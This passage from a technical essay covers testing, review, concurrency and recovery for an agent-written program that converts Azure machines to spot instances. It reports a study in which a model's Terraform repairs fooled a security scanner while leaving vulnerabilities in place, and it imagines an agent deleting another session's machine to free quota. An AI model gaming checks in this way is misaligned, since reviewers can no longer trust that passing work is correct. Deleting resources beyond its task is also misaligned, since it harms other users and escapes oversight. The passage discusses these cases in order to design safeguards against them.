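- Two machines and a quota of exactly 8 virtual CPUs, to confirm that the guard doesn't stop one machine too early.
- A machine that already has spot priority, which the program should skip. The draft has no check for this and would rebuild the machine for no reason.
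- A second run with the same list after the program has stopped partway.

The last test would show that the guarded program can't resume from its original list. The program converts ten machines and stops at the eleventh. If the company then obtains a larger quota and runs it again with the same list, the first `read_machine` call returns an error because the first ten names no longer exist, and the program stops immediately. It does no damage, but it needs a new list to finish the job.

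The agent that wrote the program shouldn't be the only author of its tests, because a mistaken belief can end up in both. If the agent wrongly thinks that an image includes every data disk, it may write a program that relies on this and a mock that behaves the same way, so the test will pass despite the error.

Deriving the tests from the program's text doesn't solve this problem. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes AGENTIC-PBT, a prompt for an agent that finds properties in a program's code, comments and callers. If a test fails and the agent judges the failure a false alarm, it revises the test. A prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) likewise limits the agent to properties explicitly claimed in the code. This avoids many unfounded bug reports, but a program that never mentions a quota would get no test for one. An agent reviewing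 its own work could also dismiss a real failure as a false alarm.

An agent that knows which check it has to pass may satisfy the check without solving the problem. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave language models Terraform files and a security scanner's warning about each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's repairs removed the warning in 83.3% of 96 cases. The researchers could compare the Terraform plans before and after repair for 14 real-world files. Ten of those repairs removed the warning but left the vulnerability in place. In a typical case, the model rearranged a permission so that the scanner no longer recognised it, although it still gave unrestricted access.

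Noronha and colleagues' training environments suggest a better way to write the tests. AutoGym defines the criteria for success before it builds the environment, and the agent under test never sees them. AutoGym doesn't change a valid task because an agent fails it. For the twelve machines, an engineer or a separate agent could write the tests from the company's request, its policies and the provider's documentation, without looking at the program. The program's author could add tests but not change or remove any. A separate agent may share the first agent's misconceptions, especially if both use the same model, so an engineer should at least write the expected results for any test that involves a deletion.

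### Injecting faults

Some failures are hard to produce on demand, even in a real account. For example, a tester can't make Azure run out of spare capacity halfway through a test. Fault injection simulates these failures by using a small piece of software between the program and the provider to return an error at a chosen call.

The software can block a request before it reaches the provider, or let it through and discard the response. The program gets the same timeout in both cases, but after a `delete_machine` request, the machine still exists in the first case and is gone in the second.

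| Injected fault | What is left | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| `save_image` request blocked | The standard machine | Stop without deleting anything |
| `delete_machine` response lost | Only the image | Report that the machine may be gone and name the image |
| `create_spot_machine` refused for lack of capacity | Only the image | Raise an alarm and keep the image |
| `create_spot_machine` response lost | The image and a spot machine whose name the program doesn't know | Look for the new machine before trying again |
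| `assign_address` request blocked | A spot machine with the wrong address | Report the machine and the address it should have |

If someone later added automatic retries to the program, a lost response to `create_spot_machine` could cause it to create a second copy of the machine, using another 4 virtual CPUs of quota. Both copies might then start the same batch job.

These tests can cover every call. For a machine with a fixed address, the guarded program makes seven calls, of which three only read information and four change something. Each read needs one test, because blocking the request and losing the response have the same effect. Each of the other four needs two tests, one for each failure, which makes 11 runs. After each run, the tester should check what exists in the account as well as what the program reported. Fault injection shows how the program responds to a failure, but not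 how often that failure will occur.

### Starting with a few production machines

The production account may differ from the test account in ways nobody recorded. It may have a policy that forbids certain images, or another system may depend on a machine's old name. A staged release limits the damage from such differences by converting a few machines first and checking them before continuing. The company might convert one machine whose work is easy to repeat, then three more, then the remaining eight.

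This approach works only if the company waits long enough between batches. A machine may run an important job only once a month, and Azure may not evict a new spot machine until weeks after the conversion. The early batches may also not reveal problems that depend on the total number of machines. Without the quota guard, the first four conversions would succeed, but the eleventh, in the last batch, would fail.

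### What sixty clean conversions would show

Suppose the program converts 60 test machines without a failure. If each conversion has the same probability `p` of failing, and the results are independent, the probability of 60 successes in a row is `(1 - p)^60`. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which the probability is 5%:

```
(1 - p)^60 = 0.05
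p = 1 - 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049
```

The test therefore excludes only failure rates above about 4.9% per machine. The true rate could be far lower, but 60 successes are not enough to show that. If the rate were 4.9%, the probability of at least one failure among the twelve production machines would be:

```
1 - (1 - 0.049)^12 = 0.45
```

An upper limit of 45% on the chance of failure is far too high for a program that deletes machines. To bring it down to 5% for the whole job, the company would need about 700 clean conversions in a row. That would be expensive, so for rare failures it makes more sense for the program to leave the machines recoverable.

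The calculation also requires the tests to be representative of the production run. If none of the 60 test machines has a data disk, the tests provide no evidence about machines that have one. The tests may also not be independent of each other. Sixty conversions on one quiet afternoon may all benefit from the same spare capacity, so they provide less evidence than sixty spread over several weeks.

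The quota violates both assumptions. If the tester converted one machine at a time and deleted each new spot machine before the next test, the draft without the guard would pass all 60 tests but fail on the eleventh production machine every time. If the tester instead grouped the 60 conversions into five rehearsals of twelve machines, with the production quota of 40 virtual CPUs, the first rehearsal would expose the problem.

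## What a human reviewer can and cannot learn from the program

An engineer has to approve the program before it runs on the twelve production machines. Reading the agent's summary would be quicker than reading the program. Suppose the agent writes, "I save an image of each machine and convert it to spot, skipping any machine I can't convert safely."

The summary may be accurate, but the word "safely" in it could refer to data disks, the quota or something else, and the program's text, not the summary, controls what happens. If ordinary software runs the program, every operation in every run appears somewhere in that text. The program is interpretable in the sense that an engineer who searches for `delete_machine` will find every place where a deletion can occur and the conditions that lead to it.

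The claim holds only if the software runs exactly the text the engineer read and that text can't start other code, such as a shell command. Each operation also needs a fixed meaning. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same place on the screen can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from the text what a program made of clicks would do, even though its steps are fixed.

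### What the text leaves out

The program doesn't include the agent's reasons. It sets `kind=specialized` because a generalized image failed in the first run, but a reader sees only the setting. It also converts one machine at a time, and a reader can't tell whether Azure requires this or the agent was being careful. An engineer who wanted to speed up the job might remove this limit.

The program also omits anything the agent learned but didn't use. An agent that has seen a conversion destroy a data disk could write the same program as an agent that has never tried a conversion. If a check is missing, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent overlooked the danger, judged it unimportant or left the check out on purpose. The program therefore reliably shows what the software can do, but not what the agent knows or intends.

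A remaining call to a language model leaves another gap. Suppose the program contains these lines:

```
answer = ask_model("Can this machine's work be interrupted?", old.tags)
if answer is "yes":
    convert(machine)
```

A type can limit the answer to "yes" or "no", and the program's text shows that the conversion depends on that answer. But nobody can tell from the text which machines will get a "yes", so the engineer has to treat both answers as possible for every machine, including the payroll server.

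### Readable copies of neural networks

Researchers tried to turn learned behaviour into readable rules well before language models could manage servers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Modern policies are usually neural networks, which are hard to read and verify.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, an algorithm that copies a network's policy into a decision tree. A decision tree selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. VIPER first runs the network and records each situation and the action the network chooses. It trains a tree on these examples, then runs the tree and looks up what the network would have done in each new situation, because the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would never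 have reached. VIPER adds the new examples to the old ones, trains another tree and repeats the process.

Some mistakes cost more than others, so VIPER gives each situation `s` a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) - min over actions a of Q(s, a)
```

`V(s)` is the total reward that the network collects from `s` onwards. `Q(s, a)` is the total reward if it first takes action `a` and then continues as usual. The weight is large when the worst action would greatly reduce the total reward, so the tree learns those situations more accurately.

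On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that matched the network's perfect score. An otherwise similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played 50 test games perfectly, as the network had. A solver then searched all permitted starting positions and found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network didn't lose from that position, so the two policies differed despite their identical test scores. Bastani and colleagues added one rule at the top of the tree and proved that the new version never loses. They could not determine whether the network had other losing positions.

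Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, copied networks into short programs instead. A person first writes a sketch, which limits the form that the program can take. The search then tries programs similar to the current one and keeps whichever comes closest to the network's actions. Like VIPER, it adds situations that its own program encounters. One resulting program controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. In simplified form, it reads:

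```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track:
    aim for an engine speed of 0.44
otherwise:
    aim for an engine speed of 0.40
```

The program uses only two of the car's 29 sensors and is easy to follow. But a reviewer cannot tell from it why the target is 0.44, which came from a search for values that make the program imitate the network. Verma and colleagues proved limits on how abruptly the program changes the acceleration when the engine speed is steady. They did not test whether people understood their programs, writing that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

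The programs were slower than the networks, taking about 62 seconds instead of 54 to lap the easier training track. But they finished races on four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on all four. This looked like evidence that programs cope better with new situations.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs had succeeded partly because they drove slowly, so the team trained new networks with less reward for speed. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. Of those 13, 76% also completed the first of the two unfamiliar tracks paired with it, and 69% completed the second. Only 4 of 15 networks learned the harder training track, but all four also completed both unfamiliar tracks paired with it. Verification is therefore a stronger argument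 for programs than better performance in new situations.

Other work has shown the limits of copying a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the copied tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the same gap for programs by keeping the network close to what a program can express, as Rajabpour and colleagues explain. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can list the rules behind any one decision in such a tree, but a person can't work through the whole tree.

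VIPER has to reproduce a network's choice in every situation, so it could differ from the network in any of them. The conversion program only has to record a procedure for one job, and it can stop at any case the procedure doesn't cover, so it can be short. But approving it gives the engineer no evidence about how the agent would behave on another job.

### What to put beside the program

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, distinguish whether a change is correct from whether a reviewer can assess it efficiently. If the author provides no rationale or evidence, the reviewer has to reconstruct them. For the twelve machines, the following items would fill most of the gaps in the text:

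| Item | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each dependency | Traces | `create_spot_machine` used `image-2`, which only `save_image` had returned |
| Irreversible steps | A list of operations that an engineer has marked | `delete_machine`, once for each machine |
| Untested branches | A log of the lines that ran during testing | No test reached the branch for data disks |
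| Assumptions behind the proof | Contracts and the verifier's settings | Nobody else uses the spot quota between the check and the creation |
| Rejected alternatives | Traces and the agent's notes | A generalized image failed; nobody tried rebuilding from the existing disk |

TraceCompiler already keeps evidence for each dependency. It also labels every call in a trace, for example as essential, part of an error recovery, or a lookup whose result nobody used. El Yadouni and Li use these labels to decide which calls to remove, but a reviewer should also see the removed calls. These would include the quota lookup from the third run, and an engineer who knew about the quota might notice that the lookup had been removed.

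Software, rather than the agent, should produce as much of this material as possible, because an agent that misunderstands data disks may write a confident explanation of why they are safe. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recommends that review tools separate model-generated claims from evidence a person has validated. The agent's notes on rejected alternatives belong with the claims unless a trace supports them.

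### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the agent has written two versions of the conversion program. Program A begins each conversion like this:

```
old = read_machine(machine)
if old has a data disk:
    report "unsupported: data disk"
    continue with the next machine
image = save_image(machine, kind=specialized)
```

Program B lacks the check:

```
old = read_machine(machine)
image = save_image(machine, kind=specialized)
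```

The rest of the text is the same, including the quota guard. If no test machine has a data disk, both programs make the same calls with the same arguments in every test. Both pass the type checker. They also satisfy the company's rule that no run may delete a machine without a saved image, because neither the rule nor the contracts mention data disks. If one of the twelve production machines has a data disk, Program A leaves that machine alone and Program B deletes it, even though nobody has found out what happens to the data.

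An engineer who compared the two programs would see the difference immediately. But engineers normally receive only one, and nothing in Program B would make them think of data disks.

Most of the accompanying items don't help. The dependencies, irreversible steps and rejected alternatives are the same for both programs. The list of untested branches is misleading, because Program A has a branch that no test reached, while Program B doesn't have that branch. A reviewer who judged the programs by test coverage would prefer Program B.

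The list of assumptions reveals the problem, provided it includes the conditions under which the agent gathered its evidence. Every trace behind the contracts for `save_image` and `delete_machine` came from a machine without a data disk. The entries would be:

```
Program A: machines have no data disk    (the program checks this)
Program B: machines have no data disk    (NOT CHECKED)
```

A reviewer would soon stop reading a list of everything the test machines had in common. Software can shorten the list by comparing it with an inventory of the production machines and keeping only the conditions that at least one production machine doesn't meet.

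Once the engineer has noticed the assumption, the specification can include a rule that no run may delete a machine with a data disk. The verifier will then accept Program A and reject Program B, so later reviewers won't have to notice the problem themselves.

### How well people review

This material is useful only if somebody reads it carefully. The best recent evidence on this comes from ordinary software development, where an author submits a change as a pull request and colleagues can comment before it becomes part of the product.

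*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

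| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The cause was probably the volume of work, not carelessness about AI in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

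The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, and they studied only one company. The result is also less reassuring for infrastructure, because a company can often undo a faulty code change by restoring the old version, but restoring the old conversion program won't bring back a deleted disk.

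*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 33,596 pull requests by AI agents to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. 61% of the pull requests received no review. Of those reviewed, 59% had only AI reviewers and 10% had only human ones.

The gap in human review between agents' and humans' pull requests is smaller than these figures suggest. In projects that had pull requests from both, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', according to Duma and colleagues. However, about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2% on human work. A count of human reviews may therefore overstate how much independent checking took place.

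Developers describe themselves as more cautious. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners answered the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes. 55% chose their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-authored change, compared with 29% for a human-authored one. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. These answers are self-reported, and the many silent approvals at He and colleagues' company are a reason not to take them at face value.

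Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Keeping the program short may therefore help reviewers more than warning them that an agent wrote it.

None of these studies gave reviewers an infrastructure program together with its evidence and assumptions. The closest result is from Vatsa and colleagues, whose readable summaries helped people review access policies. That is encouraging, but an access policy determines whether a request is allowed, while a reviewer of the conversion program has to follow a sequence of changes. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally giving them a version like Program B, disconnected from production, and counting how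 many ask about data disks.

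## Keeping the checks valid while the program runs

Suppose an engineer approves the conversion program on Monday and runs it on Thursday. In the meantime, a colleague may attach a data disk to one of the twelve machines, or another agent may create spot machines of its own. The approval may then rest on outdated facts, even though the program's text hasn't changed.

A check can also go out of date during a run. This caused a major outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region from late on 19 October 2025 to the following afternoon (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*). Two automated processes were updating the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one process was still working slowly through an old plan when the other applied a newer plan and deleted the older ones. The slow process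 had already made its check, so it applied the old plan anyway. The other process then detected the old plan and deleted it, along with every address for DynamoDB in the region. AWS called the root cause a "latent race condition" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), a hidden fault that appears only when operations overlap in an unlucky order.

Three things can go wrong with the conversion program. The starting state may have changed since the checks, somebody may interfere during the run, or one of the program's own operations may fail halfway.

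### A changed starting state

Engineers often have good reasons to bypass infrastructure-as-code. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* lists emergency repairs, experiments with performance settings and temporary logging during debugging among the causes of drift.

The simplest protection is to repeat the checks just before the program starts. The reviewer's list of assumptions is a good basis for this. If the list includes "no machine has a data disk", software can check all twelve machines again and block the program from starting if one now has a data disk. The provider's audit log also shows changes made through any interface, but its entries can appear out of order, so it can't replace reading the resources themselves.

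NSync, the system that updates infrastructure-as-code files from this log, is more useful after the run. If the company uses Terraform and nobody updates the files, Terraform will find the standard machines missing and plan to create them again. It will also have no record of the new spot machines.

In tests on 372 changes to five public Terraform projects deployed on Amazon's cloud, NSync corrected the files on the first attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for an agent that used the same model with only general tools. With three attempts, the rates were 97% and 71%. The agent with general tools relied heavily on `terraform plan`, which treats the outdated files as correct and proposes undoing the outside change. NSync instead gives the model a short report of the differences. Without this report, NSync's success rate with three attempts fell from 98% to 60% on one project.

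One in five first attempts still failed, so an engineer should review NSync's edits. NSync also treats every outside change as one the company wants to keep. This is right for the conversion, but it would also write a colleague's accidental change into the files. A check before the run must instead stop at any unexpected change.

Reading the resources again helps only if the answers are correct. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in cloud applications, after altering some tools to return empty results without an error. In the paper's system, also called RIVA, one agent writes and runs checks and another judges the results. The system draws a conclusion about a property only after checking it with a set number of different tools. The table shows average success rates.

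| System | All tools correct | Faulty log tool | Faulty metrics tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA's improvement with correct tools seems to come more from the second check than from dividing the work between two agents, which Abuzakuk and colleagues credit for most of it. With one check, RIVA still has two agents but does no better than the ordinary agent. The figures are noisy, since RIVA did better with a faulty tool than with correct ones. RIVA scored zero with three checks because the benchmark doesn't offer three different ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept trying until they ran out of steps.

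The conversion program could check the quota in two ways, by reading the usage figure and by adding up the virtual CPUs of all spot machines in the region, including stopped ones. If the two totals differ, the program should stop and report both.

### Interference during the run

The program checks each machine for a data disk and skips it if it has one. Otherwise, it saves an image of the machine and then deletes the machine. Saving the image takes time, and a colleague could attach a disk before the program deletes the machine. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

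*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes software that watches an agent's calls for risky sequences of this kind. It can halt the sequence or replace it with a single tool that does both the check and the action. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures and rewritten prompts together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. A combined tool removes the delay a language model would add between the two calls, but a fixed program has no such delay. Somebody else's change can still come between the check and the action unless the provider carries out both as one operation.

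Locks can keep other changes out of that interval. Li and colleagues' CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the provider, uses locks to coordinate many sessions. Each session is one agent or person working on a task, with a local view that contains only the resources the session owns or shares. A single shared graph behind these views records how the company's resources depend on each other, what state they are in, and which sessions changed them and why.

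When a session submits an operation, CloudWeaver checks it against the local view and works out what the operation would change in the shared graph and which locks it needs. It does this on a snapshot so other sessions can plan at the same time. Just before sending the request, CloudWeaver repeats the check against the current graph, takes the locks and reserves any capacity the operation will use. If any of these steps fails, Azure never receives the request. CloudWeaver then rejects, queues or retries it, and reports to the session which resource is in dispute and what the other session plans to do.

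The locks protect structure. To create a virtual machine, CloudWeaver fully locks the new machine and its network card but places a weaker lock on their subnet, so another session can still create a machine in the subnet but can't delete it. The reservations protect quotas and other limits. If 8 virtual CPUs of quota remain, two sessions can each create a 4-CPU machine at the same time, but CloudWeaver holds back a third session that tries to do the same.

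Li and colleagues give an example that resembles the conversion. Agent A wants to delete a machine permanently, while Agent B wants to delete and recreate it. If B deletes it first, A gets an error, keeps retrying and eventually deletes the replacement. If A deletes it first, B recreates a machine that A wanted gone. Each agent could learn about the other's plan from CloudWeaver's report, but not from an ordinary error message.

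A test of CloudWeaver used six Azure operations from three sessions to create resource groups, virtual networks and subnets. Running the operations one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Running them in parallel without restrictions took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one of two simultaneous changes to the same network. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds by delaying only the conflicting change.

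The test covers only one sequence of operations, with a single time reported for each method, and the 18.33 seconds exclude the time needed to repeat the rejected operation. It used only the locks, so it provides no evidence about quota reservations. Li and colleagues separately checked the coordination protocol with TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems, and proved that sessions can't block each other forever. Neither result shows how CloudWeaver would perform with a large company's workload or with an incorrect rule about Azure.

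The last check before a request also uses CloudWeaver's own graph. If a colleague changes a machine without going through CloudWeaver, the graph is wrong until CloudWeaver next compares it with Azure.

CloudWeaver handles one operation at a time, so its locks wouldn't stop a colleague from attaching a disk between the image and the deletion. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of locks on single calls, and add that locking a whole workflow delays unrelated work. For the twelve machines, a reasonable compromise is to lock each one from when the program reads it until the program deletes it. This delays only people who want to change that machine.

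### The second quota shortage

Suppose Microsoft raises the company's spot quota from 40 to 48 virtual CPUs, exactly enough for twelve machines. The verifier now accepts even the draft without a quota guard, because creating a machine after `k` conversions requires `4k + 4 <= 48`, which holds through the last creation, at `k = 11`. The proof assumes that nobody else uses the quota.

The program starts with all 48 virtual CPUs free. During the third conversion, another session creates a spot machine with 4 virtual CPUs. Eleven conversions and the spot machine together use 11 × 4 + 4 = 48, so the twelfth conversion no longer fits.

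| Protection | Machines converted | Twelfth machine | Other session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the start | 11 | Deleted, with only its image left | Gets its machine |
| Guard before each deletion | 11 | Still running as a standard machine | Gets its machine |
| Reservation of 48 at the start | 12 | Converted | Has to wait |

The guard prevents the loss in this case, but the program still deletes a machine it can't replace if the other session creates its machine just after the guard reads the quota for the twelfth conversion. Suppose each conversion takes ten minutes, with two minutes between the quota check and the creation, and the other session acts at a random moment during the two hours. Only those two minutes in the last conversion can cause the loss, because the quota still has room during the earlier ones. The probability of losing a machine is therefore 2/120, or about 1.7%.

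A reservation closes the gap by making the proof's assumption true. It needs a contract of its own:

```
reserve_spot_quota(n) -> r
    before: spot_used + spot_reserved + n <= spot_limit
    after:  r holds n virtual CPUs for this run only
```

If the other session had created its machine before the program started, only 44 virtual CPUs would have been free, so the reservation would have failed before the program touched any machine.

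CloudWeaver, as Li and colleagues describe it, reserves capacity for an operation only when that operation is about to run, so it would allow the twelfth deletion and then refuse the twelfth creation. To prevent this, it would have to accept the whole plan and reserve quota for all twelve creations together.

Reservations can also delay more urgent work, so if the company converts its machines in batches over several weeks, it should reserve quota for each batch separately. The program should keep the guard in case the reservation expires or somebody bypasses the coordination layer. It still has to handle a creation that fails for lack of spare capacity.

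### An operation that fails halfway

Stopping is safe before a deletion, but after one the program may be able to do better.

The program can retry a request only if repeating it is harmless. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operation may still be in progress after a timeout. Some providers accept an idempotency key, a unique label that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. A retry is then safe until the key expires.

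Without a key, the program has to look for the new machine before it retries. Finding nothing isn't enough to justify a retry, because the earlier request could still take effect, or the list of machines could be out of date. The program should retry only after a delay that the provider guarantees is long enough to rule out both. If the provider gives no such guarantee, the program should leave the decision to an engineer.

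If retrying fails, the program may be able to compensate, which means running another operation that repairs some of the effects. How much it can repair depends on the operation:

| Operation | Possible repair | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Save an image | Delete the image | Nothing |
| Create a spot machine | Delete it | Any work it has done |
| Delete a standard machine | Build another from its image | Anything written after the image, and possibly a data disk |
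| Generalize a machine | None | The ability to restart it |
| Delete a disk that has no copy | None | Everything on the disk |

For the twelfth machine, the program could build a new standard machine from the image. Deleting the old one freed 4 virtual CPUs of standard quota, so there is probably enough quota, unless another session has taken that too. But none of the exploration runs tried this repair. The agent would need to test it first, and the new call would need a contract, and the proof would have to cover it. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

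An engineer should choose these repairs in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for having a language model find the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model may invent them. Many systems offer no repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

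Operations that cannot be undone should run as late as possible. Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, delays them automatically. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

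Atomix was tested on customer-service tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicate or unwanted effects, while most alternatives, including compensation without Atomix's other safeguards, managed at most 7%. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work did almost as well as Atomix, completing 16 of 30 (53%), but replaying can't recall an email that has already been sent. In another test, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid emails and sent all 500 valid ones. Both Atomix results depend on someone correctly marking which operations are reversible.

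For the conversion, this would mean creating each spot machine before deleting the standard one. The exploration runs never tried that order. In the second quota shortage, the program would then fail to create the twelfth spot machine while all the affected machines were still running.

### Getting a new program from the agent

When a failure has no prepared repair, the agent could take over, but this would bypass the checks when a mistake could do the most damage. Suppose Azure refuses the twelfth creation because the quota is full. An agent with permission to delete machines could make room by deleting the other session's spot machine, and the conversion would succeed. But the type checker, the verifier, the tests and the reviewer would not have checked this deletion, because it wasn't in the program they examined.

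Soteria's monitor reduces this risk by blocking calls that break a known rule. But He and colleagues explain that when the plan has no other branch, the model falls back on its own reasoning. A rule about saving images would allow the agent to delete the other session's machine if it saved an image first.

The agent should therefore have only read access to production at this stage. It can examine what went wrong and write a new program, which has to pass the same checks before it runs. That program should start from the current state of eleven converted machines and one image. If it only rebuilds one machine, checking it should take much less time than checking the original, but the machine stays out of service until the checks finish. That delay is a strong reason to prepare a repair for each likely failure and verify it along with the main program.

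Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that fixed recovery rules can work well. In 37 simulated failure cases, a planner that searched several steps ahead completed 28 tasks, and so did each of three simpler methods. Two language models did much worse when they had to choose the next step from the evidence alone, completing 9 of 58 tasks, compared with 30 when they also received the planner's advice. The models ran locally, so stronger models might need less help. The planner had a complete description of how the simulated services could behave, so it might be less reliable with real services.

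If no prepared repair works, the program should raise the kind of alarm that Yang and colleagues propose. The alarm should list the last call known to have succeeded, any call whose result is unknown, and the name of each remaining image. An engineer could then rebuild the twelfth machine by hand without waiting for the agent.
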